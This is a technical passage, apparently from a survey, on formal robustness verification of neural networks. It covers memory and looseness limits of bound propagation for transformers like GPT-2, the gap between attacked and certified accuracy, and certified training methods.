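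The pattern also appeared in other architectures. A residual network for classifying photographs had 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes, and its peak memory was about 49 times the size of its weights. A tiny vision transformer with 75,000 parameters, or 0.3 MB of weights, peaked at 1,020 MB, about 3,400 times the size of its weights. The ratio was 14 for the widest network in the table above, so no fixed multiple of the weights would predict peak memory for all three.

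Memory comparisons are easy to get wrong because batch size is adjustable. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that sharding had no memory advantage when the sharded and single-GPU versions processed the same number of subproblems per round. Their early runs had seemed to show sharding using 27 times less memory because the single-GPU version enlarged its batches automatically while the sharded version kept them fixed. The published peak memory of a verifier that enlarges its own batches may therefore depend more on the GPU's memory capacity than on the network.

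### One coefficient matrix for a transformer

For the 7-billion-parameter transformer in the runtime estimate, the prompt has 1,000 tokens, and a vector of 4,096 numbers represents each token between layers. A full coefficient matrix linking these values at one layer to those at another has

(1,000 × 4,096)² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ entries,

or about 67 TB at four bytes each. That would fill about 1,400 of the 48 GB cards in Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments. It is also about 2,400 times the size of the weights, so sharding the weights would save next to nothing.

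The 67 TB estimate is low for several reasons. Each layer has four times as many hidden neurons as values passed between layers, so the matrix that bounds all the hidden neurons has four times as many rows and takes 268 TB. Separate matrices for lower and upper limits double the total. Protecting the result against rounding errors can double it again, as it did in GPUPoly, a verifier for large image classifiers (Müller, Serre et al., 2020, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*). The matrix also grows with the square of the prompt length, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens raises the 67 TB to 6.7 PB.

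Attention needs additional storage because it multiplies two sets of computed values, queries and keys, that both vary with the input. As *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes, the verifier bounds the product of each query entry with the matching key entry for every pair of tokens, then adds up the results. Here that makes 1,000² × 4,096, or about 4 billion, products per layer. Each product needs a lower and an upper plane with three coefficients apiece, so storing all the planes takes about 98 GB per layer. The planes follow from the intervals of the two factors, so a verifier can store only the intervals and recompute the planes when needed. auto_LiRPA's "economic" setting similarly saves memory by bounding such products without expanding them one by one.

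### Computing the matrix in slices

Because the rows of the matrix do not depend on each other, a verifier can compute them in slices of a few thousand, recording the resulting limits and discarding the coefficients after each slice. In the transformer example one row takes 16.4 MB, so a card with 40 GB free can hold about 2,400 rows and would need about 1,700 slices to cover the 67 TB matrix. The recorded limits take about 4 GB, with two numbers for each of the model's 5 × 10⁸ hidden neurons.

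Slicing leaves the bounds unchanged but makes verification slower. The verifier still performs about 10²² operations, on however many GPUs are available, and very small slices use a GPU inefficiently. Slope tuning makes the slices smaller still, because gradient ascent needs the coefficients from every layer that a row has crossed, and the verifier must either store them all or recompute them.

In GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues combined slicing with two other savings. The verifier first computes interval bounds and drops the rows of neurons that these bounds prove stable. It also exploits the structure of convolutional layers, in which each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. With 3 × 3 filters moved one pixel at a time, a neuron depends on a patch 2t + 1 pixels wide after t layers. After five layers, the patch covers 11 × 11 = 121 of the 1,024 positions in a 32 ×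 32 image, so the verifier can skip 88% of the columns. After sixteen layers, the patch can cover the whole image, which eliminates this saving.

These techniques let GPUPoly verify a network with nearly a million neurons on a 16 GB GPU, while standard implementations ran out of memory at around 170,000. Neither of the extra savings carries over well to language models, because attention lets a token depend on every earlier token after a single layer, and dropping stable rows saves nothing with smooth activations. Even with ReLUs, dropping stable rows works best on networks trained to be provable. GPUPoly took a median of 0.54 milliseconds per image on a digit classifier with 48,000 neurons trained this way, and 266 milliseconds on an ordinarily trained one with 88,000.

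*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which needs less memory because it avoids the large matrices. It uses interval bounds for all hidden neurons and runs the backward pass only from the outputs, so the matrix has one row per output. On the ordinarily trained digit classifier, Müller and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP verified none of the 9,901 correctly classified images, while GPUPoly verified 8,885. On a classifier trained with CROWN-IBP, CROWN-IBP verified 9,332 of 9,820 images and GPUPoly verified 9,338.

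Even a matrix with one row per output is large for a language model. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so proving that its top choice for the next token stays the same means bounding that token's margin over 50,256 rivals. For the 1,000-token example, a vocabulary of that size would need about 820 GB of coefficients in one pass. Slicing works here too. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents the settings of α,β-CROWN, lists a default of 32 rival labels at a time, with GPU memory as the constraint. At that setting, one prompt needs about 1,570 batches.

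*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reduces the number of outputs instead. It treats only the leading candidates exactly and bounds the rest of GPT-2's vocabulary with a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. This shortcut makes the bound looser. In one set of 50 samples, 25 passed the check on the leading candidates and failed only because the bound on the remaining tokens was too loose.

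### Varying fewer tokens

Proving a narrower property also shrinks the matrix. If the property allows only some tokens to change, any value that cannot depend on those tokens is constant and needs no coefficients. Most language models use causal masking, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Changing the last token of a prompt therefore affects only one position, while changing the first can affect all of them.

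The verifier can also compute bounds forward instead of backward, writing each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the varying inputs. The matrix then has one column per varying input and one row per affected value. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), which introduced the first verifier for transformers, bounds attention layers this way because tracking every dependency backward takes too much time and memory. It keeps the backward pass for the other layers, where backward bounds are tighter.

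The sizes below are for one matrix in the 1,000-token example.

| Tokens that may change | Backward pass | Forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| The last one | 67 MB | 67 MB |
| The last ten | 6.7 GB | 6.7 GB |
| The first one | 67 TB | 67 GB |
| All of them | 67 TB | 67 TB |

Proving robustness only to changes in the last token can reduce memory by up to a factor of a million, but this is a weaker property, because a change to an earlier token could still alter the answer.

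When every token may change, causal masking reduces the matrix from 67 TB to about 34 TB if the tool stores it in blocks. A value at position i has no coefficients on later positions, so just under half of the matrix is zero. The saving is larger for values early in the prompt. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) certified individual attention heads of GPT-2 small on prompts of 19 to 22 tokens, many of them at the fifth token, where a head attends to only five tokens. A matrix covering five tokens has about a twentieth of the entries of one covering 22. But a model predicts its next token from the last position, which attends to the whole prompt.

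### Slopes at this size

Slicing does not solve the storage problem of tuning the slopes, because the verifier has to keep them between steps of gradient ascent. If every hidden neuron in the example model had its own set of slopes for all the neurons in earlier layers, the verifier would have to store about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ slopes, or roughly half an exabyte. auto_LiRPA has an option to share one set among all neurons in a layer, which would cut the total to about 33 GB. Its documentation recommends this option for very large models and describes the resulting bounds as slightly looser, but does not say how the looseness grows with model size. MathWorks lists the corresponding α,β-CROWN setting as off by default.

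Branch and bound then needs slopes for every subproblem. With a single specification and one slope per hidden neuron, the slopes for one subproblem take 32 × 1,000 × 16,384 × 4 bytes, or about 2.1 GB. A 48 GB card would hold at most 22 subproblems, even with the weights stored elsewhere. If the sixtyfold excess in Vorobyov and Ilyushin's digit classifier also applied here, one subproblem would need about 126 GB, too much for the card.

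## How bounds loosen with depth, attention and input size

A verifier can finish on time and fit in memory but still prove nothing because its bounds are too loose. For example, if a network outputs probabilities, the interval from 0 to 1 is a sound bound on every output and takes no computation, but it is too loose to prove any useful property.

Computed bounds can be almost as uninformative. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports output bounds for a transformer with 265,000 parameters. The interval bounds were 1,141.6 units wide at both ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. Its own method gave intervals about five times narrower, but these also stayed 233 to 234 units wide as ε grew tenfold. Neither bound was measuring the effect of the perturbation. Both probably reflect limits that the architecture imposes for every input, such as the one from layer normalisation described below.

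More hardware shortens a run, but the same method run on it gives the same bound.

### Interval width and depth

An interval has a centre c and a radius r, half its width, so l = c − r and u = c + r. Substituting these into the IBP formulas gives

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. After k linear layers with the same weights, the radius is |W|ᵏr. For large k this grows like ρᵏ, where ρ is the spectral radius of |W|, its largest eigenvalue. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the same rate. The true radius is |Wᵏ|r, which takes absolute values only after multiplying the layers together, so positive and negative weights can cancel first.

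For example, let W be the matrix from the earlier two-input example, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2. Applying it twice returns the original input, so after any even number of layers the true range is still [-1, 1]. The spectral radius of |W| is √2, and IBP's radius after k layers is 2^(k/2), which is 2 after two layers, 8 after six and 65,536 after 32. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) shows that interval bounds grow exponentially with depth even for maps like this one, which preserve lengths and leave the best possible bound unchanged.

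Width also increases ρ. Suppose a layer has n inputs and n outputs, with random normal weights of standard deviation 1/√n, which keeps the length of a typical vector about constant. The average absolute weight is then √(2/(πn)), and ρ is roughly n times that, or √(2n/π). This is about 13 for 256 neurons and 51 for 4,096. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that the tightness of IBP falls exponentially with depth in randomly initialised linear networks, whatever the variance of the weights. ReLUs slow the growth because they cut off the negative part of an interval and never widen it.

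Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect in digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, at ε = 0.02. The table shows how far the output bounds moved from CROWN's when their tensor-parallel verifier used interval bounds for some hidden neurons. Where the table gives two values, the first is for a network they built and the second for one from the VNN-COMP contest.

| Layers | Largest shift in lower limit | Largest shift in upper limit |
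|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁸, 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸, 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 2.51, 5.64 | 2.49, 3.98 |
| 6 | 792 | 750 |

The two-layer networks have no ReLU between the split layers, so they needed no interval bounds, and their tiny shifts are rounding error. Only the rows for four and six layers show growth. In the contest networks, going from four to six layers multiplied the shift by 140 for the lower limit and 188 for the upper, or about 12 and 14 per layer.

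Extending those rates to 32 layers gives shifts of about 7 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³². These figures are only illustrative, because each rate comes from two separately trained networks and the shift measures the distance from CROWN's bound, which is itself loose. Transformers also contain operations that cap the growth. The exact figure hardly affects the verdict, because a lower limit that is 792 units too low already gives "unknown" unless a classifier's scores differ by hundreds.

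### Relaxing neurons one at a time

CROWN avoids this kind of growth in purely linear networks but loses accuracy at every unstable ReLU. The tightest convex region around a single ReLU is a triangle, with the ReLU forming its two lower edges and CROWN's upper line forming the top. CROWN replaces the two lower edges with a single line, while a linear programming solver can use the whole triangle.

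Salman and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that many verifiers, including CROWN, belong to one family of relaxations that treat each neuron separately. They then used a large amount of computation to solve the tightest relaxation in the family on trained networks. Much of the gap between existing verifiers and attacks remained, so better slopes or solvers within the family could not have closed that remaining gap.

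A variation on the earlier example shows where the looseness comes from. Take y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ with both inputs in [-1, 1], and find the maximum of max(0, y₁) + max(0, y₂). Each y lies in [-2, 2], so IBP gives an upper bound of 4. The upper line for each ReLU is (y + 2)/2, and the two lines add up to x₁ + 2, which gives an upper bound of 3. The true maximum is 2, because y₁, y₂ and their sum 2x₁ are each at most 2.

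The triangles cannot express that last fact, since each describes one neuron. A constraint on both neurons can:

max(0, y₁) + max(0, y₂) ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 1.

The left side is a convex function of the inputs and the right side is linear, so checking the four corners of the input square proves the inequality. The right side equals x₁ + 1, and the bound becomes exactly 2.

Multi-neuron methods search for constraints that link several neurons. Choosing these constraints is hard because a layer with 16,384 unstable neurons has about 134 million pairs. BICCOS is one method for choosing them, and its cutting planes helped far less on larger networks than on a small one.

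Interval analysis also has a limit that training cannot remove. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The theorem shows only that such a specification exists, so the specifications that matter in practice may still be provable. For example, mostly interval-based bounds were enough to verify most images on the digit classifier trained with CROWN-IBP.

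### Products of queries and keys

In an attention layer, the verifier must bound products of queries and keys, both of which vary with the input. Each attention head adds these products into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then outputs the weighted average of the values, a third set of vectors that also vary with the input.

Suppose q lies between q₁ and q₂, and k between k₁ and k₂. Since (q − q₁)(k − k₁) cannot be negative,

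qk ≥ k₁q + q₁k − q₁k₁.

The right side is a plane, which CROWN can propagate backward. At the opposite corner, where q = q₂ and k = k₂, the plane lies below the product by (q₂ − q₁)(k₂ − k₁). Doubling the width of both intervals quadruples this error. An attention score sums one such product for each entry of the query and key vectors, which have 64 entries in GPT-2.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi et al., 2020) used planes of this kind. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert et al., 2021) used zonotopes, which write each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms between −1 and 1, so terms that two values have in common can cancel. Polynomial zonotopes also keep products of noise terms. If q and k both equal the noise term a, a polynomial zonotope stores their product as a², which lies in [0, 1], while interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. Ladner,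 Mhadhbi and Althoff extended polynomial zonotopes to transformers in 2025, on classifiers with far fewer than a million parameters.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* adds constraints to polynomial zonotopes and applies them to GPT-2. The table shows how often each method certified that the token with the highest attention weight stays the same. The attack column gives the share of cases in which a search found no change.

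| Model and layer | ε | Attack | New method | IBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, width 8, layer 1 | 0.01 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2 small, width 768, layer 1 | 0.001 | 72.7% | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2 small, width 768, layer 2 | 0.001 | 78.1% | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, width 1,024, layer 2 | 0.001 | 83.1% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

CROWN beats IBP on the toy model but loses to it on GPT-2, so a ranking of methods on small models can reverse on larger ones. CROWN loses on GPT-2 because it relaxes the 64 products in each attention score separately. If two of the products are ab and −ab, they sum to zero, but the errors from their separate planes still add. The IBP variant in this comparison preserves the cancellation by combining the query and key weights before taking absolute values.

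The last two rows compare the same layer in models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. At the same radius, the gap between the attack and the new method grows from 30 to 70 percentage points. The researchers attribute the wider gap to keeping only 128 of the thousands of directions in which the first layer's output can move, which they regard as an engineering problem. Keeping more directions takes more time, and GPT-2 medium already took about 2,700 seconds per sample. The layer 2 figures also rely on sampled error estimates, which the last part of this section examines.

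Products are hard to bound partly because of computational complexity. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* proves that finding an attention head's exact worst case is NP-hard even with only two tokens, if the query and a key can both vary within boxes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate that worst case to within 0.5% of the output's range once the score can vary by a constant amount, between 1.12 and 2 in the theorem.

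If the query is fixed, the problem becomes easy. Let sⱼ be the score of token j and hⱼ its value in the direction of interest. The head's output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0.

With a fixed query, each term depends on one token, so the verifier can maximise the terms separately and add the results. The λ at which the total reaches zero is the exact worst case. If a property fixes the last token of a prompt and varies the others, the query at the last position is fixed in the first layer. From the second layer on, the vector at that position contains information from earlier tokens, so the query varies.

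When queries vary, the paper bounds attention scores and values jointly. The error of this certificate shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. The error of interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to the radius, as does the output's true movement, so interval bounds overstate that movement by a fixed fraction however small the radius. The new certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. It covers single heads with directly perturbed inputs, so it does not show how errors add up across twelve layers.

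### Softmax and layer normalisation

If two scores both lie in [-1, 1], each softmax weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding the weights separately allows both to be 0.88, although they must add up to 1. If both tokens have the value 1, the attention head always outputs 1, but the separate bounds allow an output of 1.76.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute the exact minimum of the softmax-weighted average, given an interval for each score and a fixed coefficient for each token. Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the average in only one direction, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. The tokens with the lowest coefficients take their highest scores, and the rest take their lowest. Checking every cutoff between the two groups takes K + 1 cases for K tokens, instead of 2ᴷ. The paper proves that no sound method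 can give a tighter bound from the score intervals alone.

On small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 tokens and ε = 0.03, the exact method verified 77.8% of images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. The gain was smaller in more complete models. In a full transformer block on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, combining the method with CROWN raised certified accuracy at ε = 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%, while ordinary accuracy was 70.8%. The bounds remain loose because the score intervals omit information, including how scores depend on each other and on the values. All of these models had a single block.

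Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. If the lower bound on the standard deviation is near zero, the upper bound on the quotient is very large. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports interval widths of about 10¹⁵ for this reason in BERT-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters.

Layer normalisation satisfies an identity that keeps the bounds from blowing up. The d normalised entries add up to zero and their squares add up to d. If one entry is z, the others add up to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(d − 1). Hence z² + z²/(d − 1) ≤ d, and |z| ≤ √(d − 1), which is 27.7 for GPT-2 small. This bound holds after every normalisation, at any depth. In a small two-layer transformer at ε = 0.1, using the identity cut the average output width of a polynomial zonotope from 4,481 to 8.3. Without it, the zonotope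 was far looser than plain interval bounds, which gave 76.6 and take the least compute.

This cap does not depend on ε. Once the bounds reach it, they describe what any input could produce.

### More inputs

The output can move further when a property lets more input numbers vary. If a linear function of n inputs has coefficients of equal size and a Euclidean norm of 1, an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε can change its output by up to ε√n. That is 28ε for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, and about 2,000ε for a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each. The function can change by this much, so tighter bounds cannot remove this movement. The movement also widens the intervals inside the network, which increases the error of each relaxation.

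The same factor enters bounds that use Lipschitz constants. Troxell and colleagues use the fact that softmax shrinks Euclidean distances by at least half. But changing each of a token's d coordinates by ε can move it a distance of ε√d, and the constants of successive layers multiply. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* calculated a rigorous bound on the error of a linear approximation in a four-layer toy transformer at ε = 0.005. The bound was 1.15 after one layer, 10.7 after two and 125 after three. Developers can slow this growth by training transformers to have small Lipschitz constants.

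Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi varied the number of tokens in synthetic attention problems at ε = 0.02, with 600 trials per length. Their exact softmax bound certified 18.0% of the problems with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Among their digit classifiers, however, the 49-token model had a higher verified share than the 16-token model. Those models also differed in patch size, so token count alone does not predict tightness.

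### The GPT-2 next-token certificates

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also makes the most ambitious attempt described here to bound a complete language model. It tests whether GPT-2 small's top prediction for the next token could change if every number encoding the prompt can change by up to ε.

For the 20 tokens with the highest scores on the original prompt, the method approximates the scores by linear functions of the perturbation, adds an allowance for the approximation error, and checks that the top token stays ahead of the other 19. It uses a looser bound for the remaining tokens. A token's score is the dot product of the model's final vector and a fixed vector for that token, so if the final vector moves by at most R, the score changes by at most R times the length of the fixed vector.

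A proof needs a guaranteed upper limit on R, but the researchers estimated one by running the model on 20 randomly perturbed inputs and doubling the largest movement they saw. They also used sampling to estimate the allowance for the approximation error. They tested 50 prompts at each radius, which took about 22 seconds per prompt.

| ε | Certified | No change found by attack | Certified prompts that an attack flipped |
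|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% | 0 |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% | 0 |

At the largest radius, 20 of 50 prompts passed (40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 55%). Most failures came from the bound on the remaining tokens.

The doubling of R is an empirical choice. Earlier drafts multiplied R by 1.5, and an attack then flipped two certified samples, one at ε = 0.0005 and one at ε = 0.001. In both, the top token led by less than 0.012. The researchers acknowledge that this violated soundness. Raising the multiplier to 2.0 removed both cases and lowered the certified share at the largest radius from 54% to 40%. The paper nevertheless describes all its certified results as sound.

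The paper argues that a rigorous limit on the approximation error always exists and is larger than the sampled estimate. In the toy transformer, the estimate was at most 1.33% of the rigorous limit. This comparison shows only how loose the rigorous limit is. It does not support the estimate, because the true error could lie anywhere between the two.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find the worst case when many inputs vary. For a linear function with equal-sized coefficients on 6,144 inputs, the number in the paper's GPT-2 attention tests, random changes of ±ε typically move the output only about 1/78 as far as the worst change does. The shortfall may be much smaller for the length of GPT-2's final vector, which depends on many directions at once. The two flipped samples prove that a multiplier of 1.5 did not cover all the errors, and the method does not guarantee that 2.0 does on other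 prompts.

The multiplier may not have addressed the cause of those failures. With a lead below 0.012, the closest rival had to be among the top 20 tokens, which the linear approximation covers. If the attack flipped the answer to that rival, the first check was wrong, and a larger R may have rejected the prompt for a different reason.

The experiment shows that approximate bounds for a 124-million-parameter model can be computed in seconds and can agree with attacks at small radii. Over 150 pairs of prompt and radius, a search with 2,000 random samples and ten targeted attacks of 50 steps each found no error in the final certificates. But the pairs come from the same 50 prompts at three radii, and the researchers chose the multiplier after seeing failures among them. Even if a perfect attack found no errors on 49 new, independent prompts, the failure rate could still be about 6%.

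The radii are also small. In BERT-tiny, the two most similar tokens in the vocabulary differ by 0.03 in at least one coordinate, which is 15 times the largest radius tested on GPT-2. If GPT-2's tokens are similarly far apart, even a rigorous version of these certificates would not cover replacing a single word.

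## The gap between attacked and certified robustness

Loose bounds leave some properties undecided. Researchers count these by comparing verifiers with attacks, which are programs that search the permitted inputs for one that the network misclassifies. Attack accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and an attack fails to break. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. The attack-certified gap is attack accuracy minus certified accuracy, measured on the same network at the same radius.

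### An example with 100 inputs

Suppose that a network, an attack and a verifier together sort 100 test inputs as follows.

| Outcome | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Network misclassifies the unchanged input | 15 |
| Attack finds a change that breaks a correct answer | 30 |
| Verifier proves the correct answer robust | 40 |
| Undecided | 15 |

Standard accuracy, measured on unchanged inputs, is 85%. Attack accuracy is 55%, because the attack failed on the 40 proved inputs and the 15 undecided ones. Certified accuracy is 40%, so the gap between attack and certified accuracy is 15 points.

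True robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which the network is right and no permitted change makes it wrong. The 40 proved inputs all count towards it if the verifier is sound. The 45 inputs that the network misclassifies or the attack breaks cannot count, because each comes with a wrong answer that anyone can reproduce. So

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy,

and here the true value lies between 40% and 55%.

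Each undecided input is either robust, with bounds too loose to prove it, or fragile, with a counterexample that the attack missed. A better verifier can settle both kinds, and a perfect one would close the gap. If a better verifier proves nine of the 15 robust and finds counterexamples for two, certified accuracy rises to 49%, attack accuracy falls to 53% and the gap shrinks to four points.

### Using the gap to compare verifiers

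A comparison of verifiers has to hold everything else fixed.

1. Choose one network, one set of test images, one norm and one radius, and state them.
2. Attack every correctly classified image with a strong attack. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and has no parameters to tune.
3. Run each verifier on the remaining images with the same hardware and a stated time limit. If a verifier finds a counterexample, count that image as broken for all of them.
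4. Report all four counts, because the gap alone hides standard accuracy.

In published results for a CIFAR-10 network trained at ε = 2/255 (each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, can shift by up to two), CROWN alone certified 51.35% of the test images, and branch and bound certified 63.24%. A retrained copy of the network had an attack accuracy of 68.76%, so branch and bound cut the gap from roughly 17 points to between five and six. For a network trained by the same method at 8/255, branch and bound raised certified accuracy only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

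The size of the improvement also depends on the network. BICCOS, for example, nearly closed the gap on the small digit classifier described earlier but barely changed it on the larger cifar100 networks.

Certified accuracy cannot exceed attack accuracy on the same images, but it can appear to when the two are measured on different images. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, measured some networks' attack accuracy on the full test set but, to save computation, their certified accuracy on only the first 500 images. One network for TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, has an attack accuracy of 32.30% on the full test set and a certified accuracy of 32.6% on the first 500 images. Its certified accuracy on the full test set is 27.88%. A network for ImageNet64, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, has a certified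 accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 images and 13.96% on the full test set. That difference is too large to be chance in a random sample of 500.

The time limit matters less than one might expect. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, verified CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and found that a limit of 100 seconds left their comparisons unchanged. For one training method at 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. The last 900 seconds per image settled too few images to change the comparisons, as one would expect if the remaining images need very deep trees.

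### Weak attacks

A weak attack inflates the gap because it misses adversarial examples that exist for some inputs. Those inputs count towards accuracy under attack, but no sound verifier can prove them robust.

A weak attack can overstate robustness by a large margin. In late 2020, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, listed four proposed defences with between 0% and 1.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. An ordinarily trained network had 0%. If one of these defences had kept 50% accuracy under a weaker attack, the gap would have been about 50 points, but a verifier could have certified almost no inputs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) cites a large study in which AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original publications in almost all cases.

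Strong attacks give similar results. For five of the 2020 entries, the leaderboard showed the lower figure from the original paper because its attack had reduced accuracy by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack. This agreement suggests that accuracy under attack is close to true robust accuracy, although there may be counterexamples that every attack misses.

### Training networks to be provable

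Certified training shrinks the gap by changing the network, so a small gap need not reflect a good verifier.

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the margin is small or negative. Robust training should lower the worst loss within the perturbation region, but computing that loss exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input that an attack found, so it can underestimate the worst loss. Certified training calculates the loss from a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, so it can overestimate the worst loss.

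With two classes, the usual loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose an attack finds an input with margin 1, and IBP gives a lower limit of −4 on the margin. Adversarial training would use a loss of 0.31, certified training would use 4.02, and the true worst loss lies between them. Lowering the IBP loss makes the network more robust and tightens its interval bounds, but pure IBP training greatly reduces standard accuracy.

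Recent methods therefore mix the two. CC-IBP computes the loss from the combined margin

(1 − t) · m_attack + t · m_IBP,

where t is a weight between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, De Palma used t = 0.01 at 2/255 and t = 0.5 at 8/255. A weight of 0.01 can still matter, because IBP margins may lie far below zero. If the IBP margin were −400 and the attack margin 1, the combined margin would be −3.01. Two related methods are MTL-IBP, which mixes the losses instead of the margins, and SABR, which applies IBP to a smaller box around an attacked input. After training, a verifier with branch and bound supplies the actual proofs.

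### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with IBP, the loosest of the common relaxations, has generally given the best results, even though tighter relaxations estimate the worst loss more accurately. De Palma attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of IBP's loss.

A tighter method can lose continuity. In CROWN, for example, the slope of the lower line jumps from 1 to 0 when u falls below |l|. For a neuron with the interval [−1, 1.01], the lower line is y, whose minimum is −1. If a training step narrows the interval to [−1, 0.99], the lower line becomes 0, and its minimum rises to 0. A change of 0.02 in the interval therefore moves the minimum by 1, while IBP's lower limit is 0 in both cases. Gradient descent handles such jumps badly because the gradient on one side of a jump does not reflect the value on the other.

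The evidence from CROWN-IBP, which is partly tighter than IBP, is mixed. In the published results that De Palma compiled, IBP had higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (56.18% against 53.97% at 2/255, and 34.97% against 32.59% at 8/255), but CROWN-IBP did better on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned both methods at 2/255, the best CROWN-IBP network reached 60.94% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 55.99% for the best IBP network. The CROWN-IBP network also had higher standard accuracy, 76.33% against 69.18%.

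Some of IBP's apparent advantage therefore came from poor tuning of its rival. But CROWN-IBP is a limited test of the paradox, since it uses interval bounds for the hidden neurons. De Palma also cites work finding that networks trained with tighter relaxations have greater representational power, and cites attempts to make those relaxations easier to optimise. For now, a tighter bound that helps a verifier may not help training, so we cannot assume when forecasting certified accuracy that progress in one carries over to the other.

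### Learning from an adversarially trained network

De Palma's CC-Dist adds knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher has the same architecture as the student and is trained adversarially, so it resists attacks well but is nearly impossible to verify. The student trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty on the distance between its last hidden layer and the teacher's. The penalty compares the teacher's activations on the unchanged image with a mixture of the student's attacked activations and interval bounds, using the same weight t, so it also covers changes to the image.

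The student keeps most of its provability and gains accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, averaged over six training runs, distillation raised standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%, attack accuracy from 69.03% to 70.62% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. The gap also grew, from 5.52 to 6.19 points, because attack accuracy improved more than certified accuracy. It widened on the other three benchmarks too, so choosing the network with the smaller gap would have meant choosing the worse one each time.

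### Current gaps on the same network

The next table gives De Palma's results for networks trained with CC-Dist and for their adversarially trained teachers. The CC-Dist gaps are measured on full test sets and averaged over training runs. The teachers' gaps are approximate because their certified accuracy covers only the first 500 images. The time limit was 600 seconds per image.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Standard | AutoAttack | Certified | Gap |
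|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.2 |
| | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | about 72 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.4 |
| | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | about 42 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.7 |
| | Adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% | about 17 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 4.2 |
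| | Adversarial | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% | about 25 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, changing the training method changes the gap by a factor of about 30, even with almost the same verifier. A better verifier could certify few additional images for networks trained with CC-Dist. For adversarially trained networks, almost all the images that survive the attack remain undecided, and nobody knows how many of them are truly robust.

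The small gap at 8/255 comes with standard accuracy 23 points lower than the teacher's. Adversarial training by itself also lowers standard accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with the best ordinary classifier, which is 99.5% accurate, and found that the robust models averaged 12 points lower on unchanged images.

### Comparing the best attacked and best certified models

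A common shortcut is to subtract the highest certified accuracy in the literature from the highest attack accuracy. This gives a cross-model gap, which mixes the looseness of the verifier with differences between the networks.

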